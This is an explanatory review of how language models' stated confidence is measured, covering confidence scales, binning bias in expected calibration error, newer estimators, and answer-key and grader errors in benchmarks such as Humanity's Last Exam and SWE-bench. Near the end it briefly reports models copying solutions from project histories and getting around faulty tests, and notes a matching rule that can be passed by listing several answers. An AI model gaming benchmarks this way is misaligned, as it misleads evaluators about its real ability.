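| Model | Favorite report | Share of reports | Accuracy at that report: MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
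|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 89% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 87% | 83% | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 83% | 79% | 75% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 39% | 80% | 76% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 83% | 79% | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 75% | 71% | 67% |

A model that gives a confidence of 95 on every test will show a hard–easy effect. But for all six models in the table, accuracy falls by exactly 4 points from MMLU to GSM8K and by another 4 from GSM8K to TruthfulQA. This regularity is strange, because sampling variation alone should move each figure by a point or two.

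### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang then asked the same questions with different confidence scales. Five scales started at 0 and ended at 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Three ended at 100 but started at 20, 40 or 60. The last five had unusual limits: 0–73, 14–86, 7–79, 3–38 and 0–97. The prompt always defined the bottom as no confidence and the top as absolute certainty. To compare the results, Dai and Wang converted each reported confidence c on a scale from l to u into (c − l) / (u − l).

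They measured calibration by ECE and discrimination mainly by a version of metacognitive efficiency, a ratio that is ideally 1. The table averages their results for the six models.

| Scale | ECE | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 0–10 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| 0–20 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 0–50 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| 0–100 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 60–100 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

All six models had their best ratio on the 0–20 scale, as did a seventh that Dai and Wang tested only on the scales starting at 0.

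The 0–5 scale makes a model round its confidence to the nearest 20 percentage points. For a calibrated model with chances spread evenly from 50% to 100%, rounding would raise ECE by only about 0.01, because only the top step would be miscalibrated, by 5 points. The measured difference in ECE between the 0–5 and 0–20 scales is 0.04, so rounding probably explains only part of the difference.

A habit of saying certain numbers is a better explanation for the difference between results on the 0–20 and 0–100 scales than the steps available on each. The available steps cannot cause the difference, because every point on the 0–20 scale has an equivalent on the 0–100 scale. A model that says 19 out of 20 could have said 95 out of 100. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 chose multiples of 5 in 94% of its reports on the 0–100 scale and 61% on the 0–20 scale, where multiples of 5 mean 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

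This tendency partly persisted on the unusual scales. Only 7 of the 36 whole numbers from 3 to 38 (19%) are multiples of 5, but multiples of 5 made up 58% to 68% of the models' reports. The models also gave numbers well outside that range 9% to 21% of the time.

Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 increased ECE. Overconfidence should have fallen if the models had kept answering 95, because 95 then converts to 87.5%. But Dai and Wang report that the answers clustered even more tightly near the top, with the central 90% of Qwen3-30B's answers covering little more than one point.

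The advantage of the 0–20 scale is less certain than these averages suggest. In the two models Dai and Wang checked, most of the improvement in ECE disappeared when they used bins with equal numbers of answers. The efficiency ratio depends on a cutoff for high confidence, such as 0.9, and changing the scale changes which reports pass it. A report of 19 out of 20 passes, but 9 out of 10 does not. Dai and Wang also define both the numerator and denominator of the ratio using stated confidence, whereas the measure McIntosh and colleagues used compares confidence with task performance.

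Even the standard version has problems here. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) points out that the underlying measure is not well defined for open-ended questions, including the math problems. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes that recent work has questioned whether the ratio is independent of task performance and average confidence.

Some of Dai and Wang's published figures also contradict one another. On TruthfulQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 70% of all questions correctly. It gave a confidence of 100 on 69.8% of questions, and 75% of those answers were correct. About 58% of its wrong answers therefore had the highest possible confidence, so no right answer could rank above them. This limits its AUROC to a maximum of about 0.64, and the same calculation gives even lower maximums for the other two datasets, yet the reported average AUROC is 0.79. At least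 one of these figures must be wrong, so Dai and Wang's comparison of scales needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether a different scale would stop small models from usually reporting near-maximum confidence. Cacioli fixed the hypotheses and analyses in advance, then asked seven models 524 trivia questions. On a 0–100 scale, an average of 91.7% of their reports were 95 or higher. Cacioli also tried ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but this prompt disrupted the models' answers. Five models' accuracy fell from 59–76% with the numeric scale to less than 5%, so the experiment cannot show whether verbal categories would have reduced the near-maximum reports.

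## Binning and sample size in expected calibration error

Many studies compare models by expected calibration error (ECE), as Dai and Wang did when they compared confidence scales. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) cites small calibration errors as part of its evidence that language models forecast well. But ECE does not show the direction of the error, so a high value can come from either underconfidence or overconfidence.

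The size of the expected calibration error (ECE) can also be misleading, because it depends on the number of answers and how the researcher bins them. Small samples increase it, and wide bins can reduce it.

### How luck raises ECE

Suppose a bin holds n answers from a calibrated model, each with a chance p of being right. The observed accuracy will rarely equal p. It varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the average distance from the center of a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The expected absolute difference in the bin is therefore about

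√(2p(1 − p) / (πn))

ECE adds up these distances whether chance puts a bin's accuracy above or below its confidence, so they don't cancel between bins. If N answers are split equally among B bins, each bin has n = N/B answers and the calibrated model's expected ECE is about √(2p(1 − p)B / (πN)). The table gives values for p = 0.8.

| Answers | Average ECE, 10 bins | Average ECE, 20 bins | ECE exceeded in 5% of tests, 10 bins |
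|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The true error is zero in every row. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same problem when they simulated a calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of an image classifier. They measured its ECE on 200 answers with 15 bins, and the measured error was consistently large over a million simulations.

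This bias can create a hard–easy effect in ECE. The term p(1 − p) is largest at 50% accuracy, so chance adds more to ECE on hard questions. With 500 questions and ten equally filled bins, a calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.056 at 55% accuracy and 0.025 at 95%. Differences in sample size can matter more. In the study of eleven models, the law school puzzles had 86 questions and the true-or-false trivia had 2,503. At the average accuracies on those sets, the formula gives a calibrated model an ECE of about 0.13 on the puzzles and 0.02 on the trivia.

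Splitting a sample into groups raises ECE for the same reason. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) tested how well models' probabilities for male and female pronouns matched human judgments of which pronoun was more stereotypical. On a set of 720 sentences, Falcon3-7B had an ECE of 0.079 where it favored the male pronoun and 0.273 where it favored the female one. If one group had only 50 sentences, even a calibrated model with 70% accuracy would have an average ECE of about 0.17 on that group with ten equally filled bins. The difference between the two values is therefore hard to interpret without the size of each group.

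Random variation in measured accuracy adds less to ECE when a model really is miscalibrated. If the model's confidence is far too high in a bin, this variation narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy about as often as it widens it. The next table assumes ten equal bins, each with 80% accuracy and confidence that is too high by the same amount.

| True calibration error | Average ECE, 200 answers | Average ECE, 10,000 answers |
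|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.112 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 0.201 | 0.200 |

With 200 answers, a calibrated model and one that is overconfident by 5 points differ by only 0.011 on average. A single ECE from the calibrated model has a standard deviation of about 0.017, so a test of this size will often rank the two models in the wrong order. In another simulation, Roelofs and colleagues found that tests with fewer than 500 answers reliably detected only errors above 10 points. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers. (They used a version of ECE that squares the differences before averaging and takes the square root at the end.)

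### How wide bins hide errors

Suppose half the answers in a bin have a stated confidence of 0.91 and are always right, and the other half have a stated confidence of 0.99 and are right 90% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to ECE even though every stated confidence in it is off by 0.09.

In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) showed that for any set of bins, the binned error can be 0 while the true error is at least 0.49. They also proved that, with unlimited data, binning can understate the true error but never overstate it. This is because |a + b| is never larger than |a| + |b|, so merging two bins can lower ECE but never raise it. Merging leaves ECE unchanged if both bins err in the same direction.

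One study measured the calibration error of an image classifier on 25,000 images after adjusting its confidences with a smooth curve. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large. Sampling noise also raises the measured error as bins are added, but with this many images it would take well over 100 bins for noise alone to double it.

Using more bins exposes real calibration errors but also adds false ones, so a rise in ECE could come from either or both.

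### Bin edges and bunched reports

Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into equal steps, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, while equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) used equal-mass bins because a good model rarely has low confidence, which leaves the lower equal-width bins nearly empty. The number of bins came from Sturges' rule, log₂N + 1 rounded up, with a minimum of five. For 1,000 questions, this gives 11 bins of about 91 answers each. With bins of that size, a calibrated model with 80% accuracy would still average an ECE of about 0.033 because of sampling noise.

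Equal-mass bins work well for token probabilities, which seldom repeat exactly, but are awkward for stated confidence, because models tend to report the same few numbers. If 40% of the answers have a stated confidence of 95%, there are enough tied answers to fill four of ten bins, and the software has to split them. Splitting them at random only adds noise. But if the software keeps them in file order and the file is sorted by subject, the bins will separate subjects, and ECE will partly measure differences in accuracy between subjects.

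When a model's reported confidences cluster at a few values, a small change to the edge of an equal-width bin can move a large share of the answers into another bin. If a model uses only three confidence levels, for example, shifting an edge past one of them moves every answer reported at that level.

| Stated confidence | Share of answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
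| 0.90 | 30% | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 0.89 | +0.06 |
| 1.00 | 30% | 0.98 | +0.02 |

A reported confidence of exactly 0.90 is on the edge between two of ten equal-width bins. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) includes the upper edge in each bin, so 0.90 falls in the lower bin and the ECE is 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.042. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) includes the lower edge instead. All three confidence levels then fall in the top bin, where the underconfidence at 0.90 cancels part of the overconfidence at the other two, and the ECE for the same answers drops to 0.018.

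Dai and Wang tested how much the number of bins affects ECE for GPT-5.2 on the MMLU questions, using the 0–100 scale. Their text reports a relative difference of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but in their table ECE rises from 0.082 with 10 bins to 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20, a 24% increase from 10 to 20. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, ECE rose from 0.115 to 0.145, or 26%. Whatever the number of bins, 0–20 was the best of the three confidence scales tested and 0–100 was the worst.

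Changing the type of bin had a larger effect. GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 with ten equal-width bins to 0.051 with ten equal-mass bins. At least part of the fall comes from cancellation, so the lower figure is not necessarily more accurate. Equal-mass bins can produce a lower ECE than equal-width bins on the same answers only if they merge some answers with opposite errors that the equal-width bins kept apart.

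A simple alternative for stated confidence is to give every reported number its own bin. The models in this test used only 15 to 28 different numbers. Errors can't cancel within a bin because all its answers have the same confidence. Chance still inflates the ECE, but often by less than with ten full bins. A calibrated model with 200 answers, half at 95% and half at 85%, would still have an average ECE of about 0.023.

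### Correcting for luck

Kumar and colleagues adopted a correction from weather forecasting. It estimates the squared calibration error, because the contribution of luck to a squared difference is easy to calculate. For each bin, the researcher squares the difference between average confidence and accuracy, then subtracts the accuracy's estimated sampling variance:

(conf_b − acc_b)² − acc_b(1 − acc_b) / (n_b − 1)

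If a bin has 20 answers, 16 of them right, and an average confidence of 0.90, the squared difference between accuracy and confidence is 0.0100. Subtracting the 0.0084 correction for sampling noise leaves 0.0016. The researcher then averages the corrected values across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Some values will be negative, and they need to stay negative so that chance overestimates and underestimates can cancel in the average.

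Without the correction, chance can raise the squared calibration error by up to about B/N, where B is the number of bins and N is the number of answers. The correction also makes the number of answers needed for a given precision grow with the square root of B instead of in proportion to B. The proof assumes that no bin is too small and that the model reports only one value per bin, as when every reported number has its own bin. The correction does not address cancellation inside wide bins. Kumar and colleagues also suggested a correction for ordinary ECE but did not prove that it is accurate.

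Roelofs and colleagues compared several methods on simulated data with a known calibration error and found that equal-mass bins were consistently less biased than equal-width ones. They also proposed ECE-sweep, which chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more until a bin has lower accuracy than the bin just below it in confidence, then goes back to the previous number of bins. ECE-sweep had less bias than the weather forecasters' correction on realistic simulated models, but more on perfectly calibrated ones.

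ECE-sweep assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Suppose a model states 0.9 confidence on half its answers and gets 60% of them right, and states 0.6 on the other half and gets 90% right. Each stated confidence is off by 0.3. With two bins, accuracy is lower in the higher-confidence bin, so ECE-sweep goes back to one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, and gives an error of zero. This is an extreme case, but most of the frontier models that guessed the age of a text's author came close to breaking the assumption.

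ECE-sweep is still in use. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) used it for all calibration measurements on 30 open models. Two of the paper's four question sets had only 421 and 504 questions. According to the simulations above, sets of that size are large enough to detect only calibration errors of about 10 points or more.

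### Two estimators from 2026

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, replace bins with a prediction problem. The researcher divides the answers into five parts. On four of them, a program learns a curve that predicts accuracy from stated confidence. For each answer in the fifth part, the researcher only needs to know whether the curve lies above or below the stated confidence. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the answer's score is

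- confidence − outcome, if the curve lies below the stated confidence
- outcome − confidence, if the curve lies above it

The researcher repeats this with each part held out in turn and averages the scores. Suppose the model states 0.9, the true accuracy at that level is 0.8, and the curve lies below 0.9. A right answer scores −0.1 and a wrong one 0.9, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.1, which is the true error. If the curve lay above 0.9 instead, the average would be −0.1.

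The held-out answers were not used to fit the curve, so chance variation in them cannot inflate this estimate on average. Errors in the curve can only lower that average. The expected value of V-ECE is therefore never above the true calibration error. This guarantee applies before the last step, in which Berta and colleagues raise negative estimates to zero. After that step, the estimate for a perfectly calibrated model averages slightly above zero.

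One test of V-ECE used the predictions of 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data, with simulated labels in place of the real ones so that the true error was known. Most methods that fit and measure on the same answers overestimated the ordinary calibration error in 69% to 98% of the tests. The versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13% to 34%, and the standard version's median estimate was 84% of the true value.

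V-ECE's advantage over good binning was small, though. ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was about as accurate as the standard version of V-ECE, and methods that reuse the same answers ranked the models within each dataset better. Many of the classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, and none were language models stating their confidence in words. V-ECE's clearest gains were on problems with more than two classes, where binning works badly.

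Chatterjee and Barber take a different approach. Their measure, rankECE, sorts the answers by confidence and multiplies each answer's error by that of the next:

rankECE = (1/N) × Σ e_i × e_(i+1), where e = outcome − confidence

Squared miscalibration can be estimated by multiplying the errors of two answers with neighboring confidence values, where each error is the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the stated confidence. Because their confidence is almost the same, the two answers should have the same miscalibration, but the chance variation in their outcomes is independent. That variation averages out of the product, leaving the squared miscalibration. If a model states 0.9 and is right 80% of the time, each error averages −0.1 and the product averages 0.01.

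The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/N, where V is the total amount by which miscalibration rises and falls as confidence goes from 0 to 1. The measure needs no bins, and in simulations it was closer to the true value than binned estimates were. The main theory assumes that no two answers have the same confidence, which is false for models that repeatedly output a confidence of 95, but an appendix extends the theory to ties.

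No method of estimating calibration error can be accurate for every possible model if confidence can take any value within a range, because miscalibration could swing up and down between the observed values and no finite sample would rule this out. Chatterjee and Barber give a formal version of this result. It matters less for stated confidence. If a model uses only 20 numbers, there are no values between them to account for, and with enough answers at each number, a researcher can measure the accuracy there.

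### Intervals and a calibrated null

Researchers often use the bootstrap to show the uncertainty in an ECE. They repeatedly draw N answers at random from the original N, allowing repeats, and recompute ECE each time. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) adds that any recalibration curve fitted to the test data must be refitted in each resample. For V-ECE, copies of the same answer would also have to stay in the same part, or the curve would be fitted to answers it is later tested on.

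Bootstrapping does not remove the bias that sampling noise adds to ECE, and it can make the bias worse. For a calibrated model with 200 answers and ten equal bins, average ECE is about 0.07. Each resample keeps the noise of the original sample and adds new noise of the same size, so the resampled ECEs average about √2 times as much, or 0.10. None of them is likely to be near the true value of zero. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, likewise found that bootstrap intervals contain the true value too rarely, especially when that value is small.

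Sun and colleagues build a confidence interval around an estimate of squared calibration error, corrected for error that arises by chance. How much the corrected estimate varies depends on whether the model is calibrated, and their method accounts for both cases. If the interval includes zero, the data are consistent with a calibrated model. The method requires a large sample and assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence.

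All these calculations also assume the answers are independent. The forecasting study by Yang, Mahns and colleagues covered 72,136 yes-or-no questions from only 1,367 events, or about 53 per event. One surprising event can affect many of its questions at once, so a bootstrap should resample whole events.

The easiest way to check an ordinary ECE is a null simulation, which keeps the same confidences and bins but makes each answer correct with probability equal to its stated confidence. This accounts for small bins, clustered confidences and irregular bin edges. With 200 answers in ten equal bins, an ECE up to about 0.10 would be consistent with perfect calibration. However, subtracting the average simulated ECE from the measured one can underestimate the true error. If the true error were 0.20, the measured ECE would average 0.201, and subtracting the simulated average of 0.071 would leave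 only 0.13.

Researchers can also test calibration with rankECE, but it is a weak test for general overconfidence. With 1,000 answers at about 80% confidence, a calibrated model would score above 0.0083 in 5% of tests. A model that was overconfident by 9 percentage points throughout would average 0.0081, so the test would miss it about half the time. The signed gap between that model's average confidence and its accuracy would be about seven standard errors from zero.

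### The limit on what binning can do

The overconfidence gap does not depend on the bins at all, because sorting the answers changes neither average confidence nor accuracy. If w_b is the share of answers in bin b, then

|gap| = |Σ w_b × (conf_b − acc_b)| ≤ Σ w_b × |conf_b − acc_b| = ECE

The inequality holds because positive and negative differences can cancel on the left but not on the right. The two sides are equal when no two bins err in opposite directions. The gap therefore cannot exceed the lowest ECE that any set of bins gives. Dai and Wang got ECEs of 0.082 and 0.051 for the same GPT-5.2 answers, so the gap on those answers was at most 5.1 points in either direction.

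The proof holds only if each bin's confidence is the average of the confidences in it. Some programs might use the bin's midpoint instead. If a model always states 100% confidence and is right 95% of the time, its gap is 5 points. But the midpoint of a bin from 90% to 100% is 95%, which equals the model's accuracy, so such a program would report no error.

The gap and ECE together also show how much of the error lies in each direction:

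- overconfident part = (ECE + gap) / 2
- underconfident part = (ECE − gap) / 2

The ten answers in the first example had an ECE of 0.20 and a gap of +0.16, so the overconfident bins contributed 0.18 to the ECE and the underconfident bin contributed 0.02. Berta and colleagues estimate similar overconfident and underconfident parts without bins.

ECE and accuracy are enough to prove overconfidence when ECE is more than twice the accuracy. Confidence cannot be below zero, so underconfident bins cannot contribute more to ECE than the overall accuracy. Mean confidence therefore exceeds accuracy by at least ECE − 2 × accuracy. Ghosh and Panday reported an ECE of 0.726 and an accuracy of 0.233 for Kimi K2, which implies a gap of at least 26 points, provided the correctness labels were right.

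Chance also affects the overconfidence gap, but it raises the gap as often as it lowers it, and its effect shrinks as the total number of answers grows, regardless of how many fall in each bin. For a calibrated model with 80% accuracy, the gap has a standard deviation of 2.8 points on 200 answers and 0.4 points on 10,000. On 200 answers, such a model would routinely have an ECE of 0.07 but would show an overconfidence gap of at least 9 points well under 1% of the time.

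## Errors in the correctness labels

Unlike binning, errors in the correctness labels can change the overconfidence gap. Let a be a model's true accuracy, α the false-fail rate (the share of right answers marked wrong) and β the false-pass rate (the share of wrong answers marked right). Then

observed accuracy = a(1 − α) + (1 − a)β

The labels don't affect the model's confidence, so the gap shifts by the difference between true and observed accuracy:

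shift = aα − (1 − a)β

A calibrated model that is right 90% of the time will look 5.4 points overconfident if 6% of its correct answers are labeled wrong (α = 0.06) and none of its wrong answers are labeled correct (β = 0). If both error rates equal e, the shift is e(2a − 1), where a is the model's true accuracy, so it is zero at 50% accuracy. The table shows how many points these errors shift the gap between confidence and measured accuracy.

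| True accuracy | α = 0.06, β = 0 | α = β = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.6 | −4.8 |
| 50% | +3.0 | 0 |
| 70% | +4.2 | +2.4 |
| 90% | +5.4 | +4.8 |
| 99% | +5.9 | +5.9 |

Labeling errors distort results most at the top of the confidence scale. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 99% confidence, 990 are right. With a false-fail rate of 6%, about 59 of those right answers are labeled wrong, in addition to the 10 that are wrong. The model's error rate then appears to be 6.9% instead of 1%, and about six in seven of the answers labeled wrong are right.

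### Wrong answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 very hard questions from many fields, and researchers use it to compare the strongest models. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the answer key for about 29% of them was incorrect or misleading in light of published research.

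*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the exam creators' own paper, reports a lower figure. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% when only one expert reviews each question. A single reviewer can be wrong too, so the number of reviewers may explain much of the difference between the two audits.

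In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all of Humanity's Last Exam and then recomputed the models' calibration. They confirmed 668 questions, corrected 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. In one medical question, the answer key attributed an eye-muscle paralysis to the reticular formation, but the correct answer was the midbrain. A model that answered "midbrain" with 95% confidence would have been marked wrong and looked badly overconfident.

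The next table shows their results on the text-only questions. Their calibration error is a root-mean-square version of ECE, like the one Roelofs and colleagues used.

| Model | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, corrected (%) | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 56 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 45 | 36 |
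| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 55 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 66 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 56 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 73 | 63 |

On average, accuracy rose by 9.0 points and calibration error fell by 8.9. This is what one would expect if the models' confidence was far too high almost everywhere and hardly changed. If the original key let no wrong answers through, the rise in average accuracy from 31% to 40% implies a false-fail rate of about 22%. (This is a rough figure, because some corrections changed the question as well as the answer.)

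The corrections removed about a sixth of the calibration error, leaving an average of 47 points. The uncertain questions could account for more of the error, but they make up only 28% of the exam. Correcting them could therefore lower the overconfidence gap by about 28 points at most, and only if the models had answered all of them correctly and been marked wrong every time.

The new key may also favor the models. Average accuracy rose from 14% to 48% on the questions whose text or answer changed, while the published figures imply about 37% on the rest. The repaired questions may really be easier, because HLE accepted only questions that models had failed, and models would fail an easy question with a wrong key. But Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers to help find faulty questions and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but a plausible answer that several models gave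 could have swayed them.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, contain errors. These include unclear questions and questions with several right answers, as well as wrong answer keys. The estimate is based on 14 experts' checks of 100 questions from each of the exam's 57 subjects. The error rate in virology was 57%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all the virology questions and 91% on the ones without errors. If it had stated 90% confidence on every question, it would have looked 30 points overconfident on the full set and almost perfectly calibrated on the questions without errors.

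Uneven errors like these can create a hard–easy effect. A subject with a bad key looks hard, and models look especially overconfident on it.

For multiple-choice tests, the number of options determines how α and β are related. Suppose the key gives the wrong option for a share k of the questions on a four-option test, regardless of their difficulty. Right answers to those questions always fail. If the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, a third of its wrong answers to them pass. So α = k, β = k/3, and

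shift = k × (4a − 1) / 3

The shift is zero at 25% accuracy, because random guessing scores 25% with any answer key. At 90% accuracy, it is 0.87k. Even if every error in MMLU were a wrong key, the shift at 90% accuracy would be only 5.6 points.

The same reasoning applies to BoolQ, a set of true-or-false trivia questions on which eleven models averaged 92.4% confidence and 82.0% accuracy. With two options, the shift is k(2a − 1), so about 12% of the labels would have to be wrong for models that were really right 92.4% of the time to score 82.0%. That is roughly twice MMLU's error rate. Label errors could easily explain some of the gap on BoolQ, but they would have to be unusually common to explain all of it.

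On very easy tests, label errors can outnumber real mistakes. If a model is right 99% of the time and 3% of its right answers are marked wrong, about three-quarters of its apparent mistakes are scoring errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove label errors and ambiguity. They found that leading models still got some elementary math problems wrong, so not all failures on easy tests are artifacts.

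### Matching rules and AI judges

When models answer in their own words, a strict matching rule will fail some right answers. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared seven ways of deciding whether a response is right. One of the most common is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the response and the reference answer. Dividing its length by the length of the response gives precision, and dividing by the length of the reference gives recall. The usual score combines the two:

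F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model says "The capital of France is Paris". Word-overlap precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.29. Several studies use a threshold of 0.5, so they would count this answer as wrong, whereas "It is Paris" reaches 0.5. How often correct answers are marked wrong depends on how wordy the model is. Santilli and colleagues, like many researchers, asked for complete sentences.

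In a comparison with human judgments of 450 responses, AI judges agreed best with people, followed by ROUGE-L recall when it required every reference word to appear. Some of the other rules, with poorly chosen thresholds, gave nearly every response the same label and showed no agreement with people. However, a model can pass the recall rule by listing several answers.

Even multiple-choice answers can be scored incorrectly. Gema and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 91% on all the questions about human sexuality but only 43% on those without errors. Both scores could come from the same set of answers only if at least 84% of the questions were faulty. The 91% score came from a public leaderboard, so the two runs probably used different prompts or different methods of reading the model's answers. A similar problem may explain the below-chance score that Ghosh and Panday recorded for Kimi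 K2.

Santilli and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as their main AI judge, giving it each response along with the reference answer. They compared its judgments with human ratings only on responses from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, so the judge might agree less with people about responses from other model families. The human raters were told to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether the response matched the reference, so their labels can reveal the judge's errors but not errors in the reference answers.

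Errors in the answer key and errors by the judge add up. If the key is wrong for 5% of questions and the judge rejects 3% of the answers that match a correct key, the false-fail rate (the share of correct answers marked wrong) is about 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03, or 7.9%.

HLE uses an AI judge to mark the model's answer and extract its stated confidence. The instructions published by Phan and colleagues tell the judge to record 100 if the response gives no confidence. A model that states 70% in nine-tenths of its responses and gives no number in the rest would therefore have a recorded average of 73%.

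Judges and scoring programs can also mark wrong answers as correct, which hides overconfidence. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that an unvalidated AI judge inflated performance on WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, by 1.4% to 5.2%. It also found that τ-bench, another test of agents, counted empty responses as successes.

### Test suites for code

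Programming benchmarks usually label a solution correct or incorrect by running tests that the model cannot see. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, a solution must pass every test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

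The review found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not mentioned in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description did not include, and 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which a model often failed. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If the tests for those 82 rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer who stated 100% confidence would score 83.6% and look 16.4 points overconfident. In practice, some solutions pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently helped by details it remembered from training. If all 31 are among the 82, the perfect programmer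 might lose closer to 10 points.

The audit would also have missed most false passes. Tests that accept wrong solutions tend to make a problem look easy, so most problems with such tests would be among the 362 that nobody reviewed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If broken tasks rejected every correct solution, a calibrated model with a true success rate of 90% would look 27 points overconfident. The real effect is probably smaller, because some models can get around the faults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

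Whether a faulty test causes a label error also depends on what the researcher asked the model. If the question was "Is your solution correct?", a faulty test gives the wrong label. If it was "Will your solution pass the hidden tests?", the label is right by definition, and a good forecaster should account for the chance that the tests are faulty.

### Errors that depend on the answer

The overall gap depends only on the average values of α and β, but measures of discrimination also depend on which answers have the wrong labels.

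Santilli and colleagues first consider errors that are unrelated to confidence once we know whether an answer is right. Their result simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

Here p is the share of answers marked right that are right, and q is the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong. With 90% accuracy, a 6% false-fail rate and no false passes, p is 1 and q is 0.65, so a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.69. This makes the model look much worse at spotting its mistakes than it is. But the errors shrink the gap between AUROC and 0.5 by the same factor for every confidence measure, so with enough data the best measure still ranks first.

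Labeling errors can make a confidence measure look better than it is if they depend on something that also affects confidence, such as response length. One common measure of confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.60 for 10 tokens and 0.21 for 30. ROUGE-L, which is sometimes used to label correctness by comparing a response with a reference answer, also penalizes long responses. The confidence measure can therefore appear to detect incorrect responses when it only detects long ones.

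To see how large the effect can be, suppose half of a model's responses are short and half are long, and 70% of each group are correct. If shortness is used as the measure of confidence, its true AUROC is 0.5. If a matching rule marks half of the correct long responses as wrong and makes no other errors, the measured AUROC is 0.68.

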